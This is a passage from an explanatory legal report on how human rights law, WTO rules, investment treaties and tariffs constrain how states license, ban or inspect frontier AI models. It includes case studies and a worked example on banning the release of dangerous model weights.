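Users can complain too, because Article 10 covers the right to receive information. In 2009 a Turkish court set out to block one website that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms authority said the only way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, which hosted the website, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who had no connection to that website, could no longer reach his own academic site.

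In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court found a violation because Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole platform and the Turkish court had not checked whether a narrower measure was possible. The European Court added that a state may sometimes restrict publication before a court has ruled on the content, but only under a law that strictly limits such bans and provides effective judicial review. A government that switched off a general-purpose model because it gave dangerous answers about one subject could face the same criticism if a filter for that subject would have worked.

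Not every user of a blocked service can bring a case. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor, complained about the blocking of two music websites, and in 2014 the European Court rejected the complaint because he could easily find music elsewhere. A year later he and two colleagues won a case about the blocking of YouTube, which had no real equivalent for the material they used. A user who loses one chatbot but can switch to several similar ones is closer to Akdeniz's position in the music case.

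Latin American states face a stricter rule on prior approval. The American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States signed but never ratified, bans almost all prior censorship. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Chile had broken this rule by banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*. If Chile required a licence before a model's release, developers could call the requirement censorship. Chile could answer that it tests what the model enables people to do, not the views in its output. That answer would be weaker if the licence also depended on the model's output about politics.

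### When can a state take away a licence?

The Covenant does not include a right to property, but the first protocol to the European Convention does. Every member of the Council of Europe except Switzerland and Monaco has ratified that protocol. The protocol lets states control the use of property in the general interest if the measure is lawful and does not place an excessive burden on the owner.

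The European Court of Human Rights treats an existing business licence as property. Megadat was Moldova's largest internet provider when it moved its headquarters between two of its offices in 2002. It told the tax authorities but forgot to update its telecoms licences. *Case of Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008) records that in September 2003 the regulator gave 91 companies ten days to correct irregularities such as unpaid fees and old addresses.

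Megadat sent its new address within days. The regulator asked the company for more information on a Friday and declared its licences invalid the following Monday, without waiting for a reply. The 59 companies that had ignored the warning only had their licences suspended for three months. Megadat had to close, while the state-owned telecoms company offered Megadat's customers a free connection. Info-Prim Neo's *ECHR finds Moldova guilty of discriminating company* reports that the court found the procedure arbitrary, the treatment discriminatory and the penalty disproportionate.

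A regulator that revoked an AI developer's training licence over a late form would risk the same result, especially if it had only warned other developers. Revoking a licence because a model failed a serious safety test would be much easier to justify. A developer that has never held a licence has a weaker claim, because the protocol protects only what people already own. A foreign developer might also have a claim under an investment treaty.

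Warnings also have to be clear. In *Case of Gospodăria Țărănească Chiper Terenti Grigore v. the Republic of Moldova* (2020), a company lost its quarry licence after official warnings that it could not have understood even with specialist advice. The authorities had not given it the expert report behind the warnings, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. An AI regulator may have good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but it should explain a failure well enough for the developer to fix the model.

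### Compulsory access and the privacy of users

Regulators may want access to a developer's systems, or to what its users type. Privacy law treats the two very differently.

Companies have some protection under Article 8 of the European Convention, which covers private life, homes and correspondence. In 2007, Norway's Supreme Court upheld a tax office's demand for a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The European Court accepted in 2013, in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway*, that this interfered with the companies' rights. It found no violation because Norwegian law provided adequate safeguards against abuse. An inspection of model weights on the developer's own computers would probably pass too, if the law set similar limits. (TRIPS protects the trade secrets involved separately.)

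Users have stronger protection. Russian law required messaging services to store all messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for a year, and to help the security services decrypt messages. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained. Telegram said it could not decrypt the "secret chats" of a few suspects without weakening encryption for everyone, and Russia offered nothing to disprove this.

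In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the storage rule covered everyone, including people not suspected of anything, and that the security services could read messages without showing the company a court order. It held that the duty to decrypt secret chats was disproportionate because it would expose all users to surveillance and hackers. The court also noted calls for other ways to investigate crime that leave encryption intact.

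A law that required developers to keep every chatbot conversation for the police would have similar faults. Many people tell chatbots about their health or their marriages, so a court might consider the intrusion even more serious. Requiring developers to scan automatically for requests about nerve agents, and to store only the flagged ones, would intrude less. A rule that makes cloud companies verify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model would be even easier to defend, because it affects few people and does not require anyone to read their messages.

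### Does a state have a duty to regulate dangerous AI?

Human rights law also imposes positive obligations, which are duties to protect people from harm by others or by nature. The most important comes from the right to life, in Article 2 of the European Convention and Article 6 of the Covenant.

The European Court set out this duty for hazardous industries in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities, methane exploded at a rubbish dump in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. The court held that states must regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, run, secured and supervised, and must inform the public about the risks.

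*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended similar reasoning to natural disasters. Mudslides threatened the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus almost every year, and one in 1999 damaged the dam that protected it. A state institute asked officials to repair the dam, or at least to set up observation posts to warn residents. They did neither, and in July 2000 more mudslides killed at least eight people. The court accepted that states have wide discretion over how to protect people and need not bear an impossible burden, but it found that Russia had no excuse for doing nothing about such a specific warning.

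In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the court applied this duty to a slower and more general danger. An association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more likely. The court decided the case under Article 8 rather than the right to life, but drew on the same principles. It held that states must set binding targets and a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality. It found that Switzerland had breached the Convention because its rules had serious gaps and it had missed an earlier target.

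A claimant who wanted stricter AI rules could cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government that signed it would struggle to claim that it did not know of the danger.

But a state can know that developers could lose control of their AI systems without knowing how likely this is. The institute in *Budayeva* had warned about a particular dam above a particular town, and in the Swiss case the court relied on reports that nearly all climate scientists and governments accept. AI experts, however, disagree widely about whether developers will lose control, and there are no past disasters of this kind from which to estimate the probability.

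The European Court does not always insist on scientific certainty. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), it found that Italy had failed to protect people near Naples from decades of illegal waste dumping, much of it by organised crime. Italy could not excuse itself by saying that nobody knew exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health. That ruling only partly helps a claimant, because the pollution itself was well established.

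The duty therefore probably depends on which AI risk the claimant raises. If a state's own testers find that a model substantially helps novices make a toxin, and the government does nothing, the situation looks a lot like *Budayeva*. For a disputed risk such as loss of control, a court might require the state to study the problem, collect information from developers and tell the public what it learns, but the court seems unlikely to order a ban.

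Claimants would also have trouble getting a hearing before any harm occurs. In the Swiss case, the court rejected the complaints of four women because climate change had not affected them severely enough. It let the association sue, but for reasons specific to climate change. On the same day, it rejected a case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over their emissions, because those countries had no jurisdiction over the young people. A person in Lisbon therefore probably could not use the European Convention to make the United Kingdom regulate a laboratory in London, even if an accident there could kill people in Portugal.

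Even a state with a positive obligation under human rights law can usually choose how to meet it, so it could seldom argue that the obligation forced it to adopt a measure that breaks a trade treaty.

### The Framework Convention on AI

One human rights treaty deals specifically with AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must also identify and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But the treaty sets no capability thresholds and does not require anyone to license models.

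The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence leaves out much of what matters for frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with other human rights law. It excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, so a model that a developer trains but never releases may fall outside it.

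The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party may either apply the treaty's main chapters to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway has chosen to apply those chapters to private companies. Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

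By late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once in force, the treaty will have no court and no procedure for individual complaints, and parties will instead report to a conference of governments.

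### A worked example: a ban on publishing dangerous weights

Suppose France made it a crime to publish the weights of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a public institute tested models for this ability. The institute finds that a French company's model has it. The company still wants to publish the weights and, after losing in the French courts, complains to the European Court of Human Rights.

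The court would probably accept that the ban restricts expression. France would first have to show that the law is clear enough. If the test questions are secret, the company cannot know how its model will score, and it would be unfair to punish it for guessing wrong. France could solve this by letting developers submit a model before publication and get a binding answer. That would make the ban a prior restraint like the one in *Ahmet Yıldırım*, so the law should give the institute a deadline and let the company appeal to a judge quickly. A six-month delay could take away most of a new model's value.

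The aim is easy to defend, because preventing biological attacks protects public safety and health. France could add that it has a duty to protect life.

The company's best arguments would be about necessity. Proposing to offer the model only through its website, with filters and identity checks, would not help it much, since France would gladly accept this alternative to publishing the weights. A better proposal would be to publish the weights with safeguards built into the model. France could answer that users can often remove such safeguards with a little further training, and that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. It should support both points with tests on this model, because the court faulted Russia for assuming harm without evidence.

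The company might also offer to remove the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and publish the model without it. The UN Human Rights Committee allows a ban on a whole publication only if the unlawful content cannot be separated from the rest. If the modified model passed the institute's test, and further training did not easily restore the knowledge, France would have to let the company publish it.

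France's case would be much weaker if similar weights were already online. In the 1980s British courts stopped newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. In 1991 the European Court accepted the ban up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but found a violation after that because the information was no longer secret. If a foreign developer had published an equally capable model, the company could argue that publishing its own would not add to the danger. France could reply that the foreign model is harder to use or will soon be out of date, but it would need evidence for this too.

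The court would also look at what the ban still allows and how severely France punishes a breach. The company could publish its research, sell access to the model and share the weights with approved laboratories. The court would probably accept a fine for a company that ignored a clear decision, but not a prison sentence for a student who reposted the file without knowing about the test.

A ban this narrow would probably survive at the European Court of Human Rights if France had good test results and no comparable model was already public. A researcher at the company could take the case to the UN committee instead, where France would get no margin of appreciation and would have to show a direct and immediate connection between the weights and an attack. This would be hard if nobody had yet tried to use such a model as a weapon. A ban on the weights of every model above a compute threshold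 would be harder to defend before either body, because many of those models might be harmless.

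## What happens to a state that breaks these rules?

A state that loses a case over an AI rule may have to change the rule or pay for the damage. In some cases it has to do neither. The result depends on which treaty it broke and who complained.

### A WTO case from start to finish

In 2008 the United States began requiring shops to label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained that American meatpackers were avoiding their cattle because keeping separate records for them cost money. The WTO found that the labels breached the TBT Agreement's ban on discrimination.

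| Stage | Time the WTO rules allow | Time it took in the meat dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations and setting up a panel | The complainant may ask for a panel after 60 days | Almost a year |
| Panel | Six months, or nine at most | Two years |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | Just over three months |
| Time to comply | Normally up to 15 months | Ten months |
| Second round, on whether an amended rule complied | 90 days for the panel, then an appeal | About twenty months |
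| Arbitration on how much the winners may retaliate | 60 days | About six months |

In December 2015, seven years after the complaint, arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by a combined total of about $1 billion a year. Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork within two weeks, before either country had raised a tariff. The United States paid nothing for the years it had broken the rules, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Retaliation may not exceed the trade the complainant is losing, and it ends when the state complies.

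This works badly for disputes about AI models. A state could keep a ban on a foreign model until a case like this one ended, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. The threat of retaliation would matter more for a lasting rule, such as a licensing threshold, and for a complainant with a bigger market than Antigua's. Antigua's right to retaliate over online gambling had little effect.

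### Appealing to a court that cannot sit

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States blocked appointments until, on 11 December 2019, too few members remained to hear a new case. It refused to fill the seats for the hundredth time in September 2026 and has refused twice more since. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members on 24 November that the WTO start filling the seats. The United States refused again, saying that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. It has listed 56 examples of this.

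Before 1995, a state that lost a trade case could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff, 2023) explains how the WTO's founders removed this veto by making adoption automatic unless every member, including the winner, opposed it. But members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges stays pending indefinitely. A losing state can therefore once again block a ruling by appealing, which lawyers call appealing "into the void".

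In September 2020 a WTO panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods breached GATT. The United States appealed a month later to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and China has never obtained permission to retaliate. India also appealed to the Appellate Body when it could not hear cases, after losing disputes about its tariffs on mobile phones and other electronics. Since 2021, EU law has let the EU retaliate without WTO permission against a country that appeals this way and refuses to arbitrate instead.

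Maruyama and Wolff doubt that the United States will accept binding rulings again unless panels stop reviewing national security claims. They propose letting a state harmed by a security measure retaliate at once, without a ruling. China could then answer American chip controls with tariffs without having to prove that the controls were unjustified. No such deal is near, and in September 2026 Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on reforming dispute settlement since December 2024. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, also expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

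### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020, some WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), agreeing to use arbitration for appeals between them until the Appellate Body works again. Appeals go to arbitrators picked at random from a pool of ten, and their award is binding. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

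The EU and all its member states belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), as do China, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore. The United States does not, and India, South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

The arrangement has produced few awards so far. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries, and Pauwelyn (2023) discusses it in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. A later one, on telecoms patents, is closer to AI. Chinese courts had threatened patent owners with daily fines if they sued in other countries, and the EU complained under TRIPS. The panel mostly sided with China, but in July 2025 the arbitrators ruled for the EU on the main point and gave China 90 days to comply.

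So if China challenged a British licence for AI training and won, the United Kingdom could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals. The United States could block a ruling against its chip controls this way, although China has not asked for a panel on them. If the United States won a panel ruling against South Korea's safety tests, South Korea could block it in the same way.

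Disputes under regional agreements can move faster because they usually have no appeal stage. In 2023 the United States challenged Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn under the USMCA. A panel ruled against Mexico in December 2024, and Mexico withdrew the restrictions less than two months later. Canada should therefore take a claim under the USMCA's source code clause more seriously than a WTO claim. But these rulings also depend on the loser's cooperation. In January 2023 the United States lost a USMCA case about how to count the North American content of cars, and more than two years later it had not complied.

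### Collecting money from a state

An investor who wins an arbitration gets money for past losses and can ask courts in other countries to help collect it. More than 150 states have joined the ICSID Convention, which requires their courts to treat an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own, without re-examining the merits. Awards from other tribunals usually fall under the 1958 New York Convention, which has more than 170 parties and lets courts refuse enforcement on a few grounds, such as a serious procedural flaw or a conflict with public policy.

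Finding something to seize is harder. Most countries' laws protect a foreign state's embassies, warships and usually its central bank reserves, so the investor has to look for commercial property, such as rented buildings or money that companies owe the state.

States usually pay or settle, but Spain has resisted paying most of the awards that renewable energy investors won against it. It mainly argues that EU law doesn't allow investors from one EU country to bring such claims against another. The EU's Court of Justice took that view in 2021, and in March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid. Courts in Australia, England and the United States have still let creditors try to collect.

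The EU argument does not cover Eurus, a Japanese wind power company that brought its claim in 2016. Ten years later, in September 2026, a federal judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay over €106 million on the Eurus award, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. Blasket, an American company that now holds the claim, can use the judgment to pursue Spanish commercial property in the United States, but the judgment does not guarantee payment.

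An AI developer should expect similar delays if it wins against a government determined not to pay. Delay is expensive for the state too, since interest accumulates and every new judgment puts more of its property at risk. Other governments may add pressure. In 2012 the United States withdrew Argentina's tariff preferences because it had not paid two awards to American investors. The next year Argentina settled five awards at a discount of about a quarter.

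If Chile had to compensate a developer for revoking permission to run a dangerous model, it could pay and keep the model switched off.

### What human rights bodies can order

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state that lost. The court can award compensation and sometimes says what the state must do, but it cannot strike down a law. A committee of the Council of Europe's member governments then checks whether the state has fixed the problem, which may mean changing the law as well as providing a remedy for the person who complained.

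States normally pay the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights orders, since the sums are mostly small, but they take longer to change their laws. In 2005 the court ruled against the United Kingdom's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. Parliament refused to repeal the ban, and the committee that supervises compliance closed the case only in 2018, after the government had let a few more prisoners vote. Campaigners who track compliance have found that almost half of the court's leading judgments from the previous ten years had not been fully implemented. A democracy that lost a case about blocking a chatbot would probably comply in the end, but perhaps too late to help the developer.

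The court can award companies large sums. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, but Russia never paid. In 2022 Russia passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments, so Google is unlikely to gain much from its victory over the YouTube fines.

The UN Human Rights Committee can only give its opinion that a state violated the Covenant and ask the state to provide a remedy, usually within 180 days. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, estimated in 2010 that states had responded satisfactorily to only about one in eight of these opinions. The opinions can still influence national courts. From 2006 the committee repeatedly found against South Korea for jailing conscientious objectors to military service. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Court required an alternative to military service.

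### Tariffs aimed at digital rules

A government that objects to a foreign AI rule can also retaliate without going to a tribunal. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs or limits on services. A practice can qualify without breaching a treaty if it is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce. DW describes these investigations as President Trump's new way to impose tariffs since the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs.

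The US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating Brazil under Section 301 on 15 July 2025 and announced a 25% tariff exactly a year later (USTR, 2026). Digital rules were one of six subjects, along with deforestation, corruption, patents and copying, ethanol, and Brazil's lower tariffs for Mexico and India. In findings published in June 2026, USTR objected that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered social media companies to take down political content, sometimes worldwide. The courts had also fined companies that disobeyed and shut down one site. In written testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen, St. Louis (2026) argued that Brazil's social media and payment rules do not violate Section 301.

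The tariff took effect on 22 July, with exemptions for many important goods (Ward 2026, *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products*). Brazil then turned to the WTO. Consultations on 25 September failed, and on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. Brazil can ask again, and it probably has a good case, since the 2020 panel ruled against very similar tariffs on China. But it may still not get an enforceable ruling, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

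The EU has received similar threats. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned that American law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European companies that benefit from the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral, the French AI developer, among them. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that the warning extended to other countries that copy the EU's approach.

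In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google nearly $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The US Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) objected to the fine and to two other decisions about Google under the same law. It called those two decisions "de facto forced technology transfer". Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation, though it is unclear whether one has formally opened. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that an investigation would take months.

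No government seems to have imposed a tariff over a frontier AI rule yet, but arguments for one are already circulating. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act disproportionately burdens American developers and could weaken the United States against China. An American official could make the same complaint in a Section 301 finding without first proving discrimination to a panel.

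### Are tariffs a bigger threat than lawsuits?

For a state that exports a lot to the United States, US tariffs are probably a greater threat than retaliation authorized by the WTO. The US tariff on Brazilian goods took a year from start to finish, while Canada and Mexico waited seven years for permission to retaliate over US meat labels. A WTO arbitrator limits retaliation to the complainant's loss, but nobody outside the United States limits a Section 301 tariff before it takes effect. Writing an AI law that complies with every treaty doesn't protect a state either, because the US Trade Representative can still find a lawful rule "unreasonable".

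But tariffs do not always make a state change its policy. Canada gave up its digital services tax, while Brazil and the United States failed to settle their differences in a year of talks. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the EU had begun to stress cooperation with the United States rather than fines on technology companies, but the EU fined Google three months later. Tariffs also raise prices in the country that imposes them, and American importers can challenge them in court, as they did successfully with the emergency tariffs.

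Few governments have enough market power to pressure a trading partner with threats. The United States, the European Union and China do, but Chile does not. A developer doesn't need market power to bring an arbitration claim, so a small state may have more to fear from a single developer protected by a strong investment treaty than from most foreign governments.

States can also negotiate a settlement after a legal ruling. A WTO panel issued its report in July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars. At the November meeting, China and Türkiye asked the other members to delay adopting the report until 17 December while the two countries look for a settlement.

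## How can a state avoid or remove a conflict?

A government has the most control before it passes a law, when it can often choose wording that serves the same safety aim but gives other states and investors fewer grounds to challenge it. If a treaty forbids the measure however it is worded, the government must either get other states to agree to change the treaty or withdraw from it.

### Six drafting choices

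A threshold based on compute or tested capabilities, with no mention of nationality, lowers the risk of a discrimination claim, especially if some domestic developers also cross it. However, the state then can't apply lighter rules to developers it has good reason to trust, so its testers spend time on low-risk companies and have less for worrying ones.

Under almost every treaty, it helps a state to have recorded the risk in writing before it made its decision, because WTO panels, arbitrators and human rights courts all ask why the state acted. India's thin record counted against it when Deutsche Telekom sued over a cancelled satellite contract. But a dangerous model may already be on sale while the state writes the record, and an attacker could learn from a detailed account what the model can do. The state can publish a summary and keep the details secret, though it may later have to show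 them to a tribunal or defend the case without them.

A state that notifies the TBT Committee early removes an easy procedural claim against it and hears objections while it can still change the text. Other members normally get 60 days to comment. Developers get the same warning, so a company could rush out a model before the rule applies. Applying the rule to models already on the market would prevent this, but would give their developers more reason to claim compensation.

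Keeping disclosed material confidential matters most under TRIPS and investment treaties. To protect it, the state can examine model weights on the developer's own computers and bar inspectors from joining a competitor for a year or two. However, outside researchers cannot check a confidential test for mistakes. A good law would still let officials warn the public and share their findings with other governments' testers.

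Refusing a licence is harder to call arbitrary if the regulator gives reasons and allows a review. GATS already requires some form of prompt review for decisions that affect services. But a judge could suspend the refusal, letting the developer run the model for months during the appeal. To prevent this, the law could keep the refusal in force during the appeal and give the judge a short deadline.

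Transition periods help a state meet the TBT Agreement's usual six-month gap between publishing a rule and enforcing it. They also help answer investors who say they had no warning, but the danger continues until the rule takes effect. A state could ban the most dangerous capabilities at once and phase in the paperwork requirements. Permanently exempting older models is riskier, because if most of them are domestic, foreign newcomers bear the burden alone.

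### The waiver for conflict diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel groups in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars by selling rough diamonds. In response, governments, the diamond industry and campaigners created the Kimberley Process. Participating countries certify their rough diamonds and refuse to trade them with countries outside the scheme, which GATT would normally forbid.

WTO members can waive a treaty duty in exceptional circumstances. A waiver formally requires a three-quarters vote, but in practice members decide by consensus. Eleven members, including the United States, Japan and Sierra Leone, asked for a waiver to give their diamond rules legal certainty, according to Rediff (2003). The WTO granted it on 15 May 2003, backdated to the start of that year.

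According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), the waiver lifts GATT's most-favoured-nation duty, its ban on import and export restrictions, and its rule against discriminatory quotas, but only for measures that follow the scheme and are necessary to stop trade with non-participants. Any other WTO member can join by notifying the organization. Congress had written the American diamond law to apply only while a waiver or a UN Security Council decision was in force. A legislature could write an AI law the same way, but the law would stop applying if the waiver lapsed.

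The first waiver ran until the end of 2006, and members have kept renewing it. The latest extension, adopted in December 2024, lasts until the end of 2030. The WTO's *Annual Report* lists 21 members that the waiver covers, including the United States, the EU, Russia and Ukraine. No government seems to have challenged the scheme at the WTO.

The waiver protects only what the scheme covers, and the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements. The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* reports that in November 2025 the scheme's participants failed for the third year in a row to agree on a wider definition. An AI scheme that worked by consensus would have the same trouble updating a compute threshold, which it would need to do far more often.

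### The CPTPP's tobacco clause

The CPTPP's negotiators wrote its tobacco clause while Philip Morris was suing Australia over plain packaging. *Chapter 29 Exceptions and General Provisions*, published by Australia's trade department (DFAT), lets a state refuse arbitration of any investor's claim against a tobacco control measure. The state may refuse even after the investor has filed, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim.

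No investor seems to have brought a tobacco claim under the agreement, so the clause may have worked as a deterrent. Other governments can still complain, and because the clause is optional, a government may come under pressure not to use it. A similar clause for AI would be harder to write, because "AI safety measure" is harder to define than "cigarette" and could describe almost any rule about software.

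Some later agreements exclude more kinds of measures from investor challenges. The agreement between Indonesia and Australia excludes measures meant to protect or promote human health. That would probably cover a ban on an AI model that helps people make biological viruses, but perhaps not a ban on one that hacks into banks.

*International investment law and public health* argues that such clauses are mostly written in response to cases companies have already brought, and leave out new risks that governments have not agreed how to handle. The CPTPP's general exceptions, for example, do not cover its investment chapter, so Japan could not rely on them if a Singaporean AI company sued it. Japan could still invoke the security exception, which covers the whole agreement.

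### The NAFTA ministers' interpretation

In April 2001 a tribunal hearing a claim by the American timber company Pope & Talbot against Canada held that NAFTA's promise of fair and equitable treatment went further than customary international law. That July, the NAFTA Free Trade Commission (2001), made up of the three countries' trade ministers, declared that the promise required no more than customary international law does. The ministers added that breaching another treaty rule does not by itself breach the rule on fair and equitable treatment.

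NAFTA made the commission's interpretations binding on tribunals, so the ministers could narrow the duty without a new treaty. The think tank IISD (2001) wrote that the ministers' note bound future tribunals and "arguably" existing ones. The Pope & Talbot tribunal thought the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, but found Canada liable even on the narrower reading and awarded the company less than $500,000. Brower also argues, in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA*, that the ministers had changed the treaty. The U.S. Department of State (2002) insisted that tribunals had no authority to disregard the commission's interpretations.

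Later tribunals generally applied the note, but it did not stop every claim, and Windstream still won under the narrower standard in its case over Ontario's pause on offshore wind. The CPTPP's commission has a similar power, so its members could declare that a state does not act unfairly when it withdraws a model that has failed a published safety test. They would do best to agree on this before anyone sues.

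### Leaving a treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investments in energy, and investors used it for most of the claims over Spain's renewable energy prices. A state's withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice, but investments made before then stay protected for another 20 years.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. Weeks after leaving, Italy refused the British company Rockhopper a permit for an offshore oilfield. Rockhopper sued under the treaty, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 for a reason that concerned one of the arbitrators, not Italy's withdrawal. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023. The United Kingdom and the EU left in 2025, so investors from the remaining countries could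 bring claims against the EU over older investments until 2045.

A data centre would not normally count as an energy investment, but many ordinary investment treaties have similar clauses, often lasting ten years or more. States can shorten this period if all parties to the treaty agree. In 2020, 23 EU countries ended the investment treaties between them and cancelled these clauses as well.

### Proposals for AI

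Scholars and governments have proposed changes to three kinds of treaty rule that could affect AI regulation.

**Source code clauses.** Jones and colleagues would prefer the United Kingdom to drop these clauses. If it keeps them, they want a narrow definition of source code that expressly excludes APIs. They would also define the exception by the kind of check rather than by who does it, so that a private auditor working for a regulator would qualify. A broader option is to follow the EU–New Zealand agreement, which lets each side adopt the data protection measures it "deems appropriate". Similar wording for AI would give regulators a lot of freedom, but the clause would then restrict very little. Technology companies want the opposite, as CCIA's proposed annex to the USMCA shows.

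McLaughlin points out that only a few investment treaties, such as the one between Japan and Armenia, have an exception for privacy. He proposes more precise duties, references to AI principles such as those the OECD adopted in 2019, and clearer rules on expert witnesses and outside submissions. He also discusses a permanent court with an appeal stage, which the EU favours. A state could cite the OECD principles to justify a disclosure law, but an investor could also cite them to challenge a secretive regulator. After the *Eco Oro* ruling, any new AI exception should also say that the state owes no compensation.

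The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026) goes much further and would remove investor claims from more than 2,600 treaties. Business groups would probably resist either change. They opposed the tobacco clause partly because they feared that other industries would be next.

The main proposal for changing the security exception is still the American one, which would let each state judge its own security measures. China and the African Group want stricter policing instead. A narrower change would add dangerous AI systems to the clause on nuclear materials, but no government seems to have proposed this. Amendments are also slow. Members agreed to one on medicines in 2005, and it took effect only in 2017.

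### What would a new AI treaty do to the old ones?

Suppose Canada and Japan join a new AI safety treaty and India does not. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if the new treaty conflicts with an older one on the same subject, the new one prevails between Canada and Japan. Between Canada and India the older treaty still applies, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it. If the AI treaty required Canada to do something that its WTO duties to India forbade, Canada would have to breach one obligation or the other.

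Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change and it does not harm the other parties. But in a 2015 dispute over Peru's duties on farm imports, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the WTO's own rules on waivers, amendments and regional agreements take precedence over Article 41. A panel might therefore apply GATT between Canada and Japan even if they had agreed to change it between themselves, though only if one of them complained about something it had agreed to.

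A WTO panel might not use the AI treaty to interpret GATT either. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the EU cited a UN protocol on biosafety, but the panel held that it was required to consider only treaties that bind all WTO members. It could still have looked at other treaties for evidence of what a word means.

Supporters could try to add an AI treaty to the WTO's rules, but any member can block that. An agreement to make investment easier has 131 participants, 79% of the WTO's membership, but other members have blocked it twelve times, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

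Regional trade agreements are easier to adapt. NAFTA listed several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and let them prevail over its own trade rules in a conflict. The USMCA has a similar list, and its three members could add an AI treaty to it. The AI treaty should also state clearly which rules prevail. The preamble to the biosafety protocol says that the protocol changes no existing rights but also that it is not subordinate to other agreements, which leaves it largely unclear which agreement prevails in a conflict.

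### A worked example: a chip club with inspections

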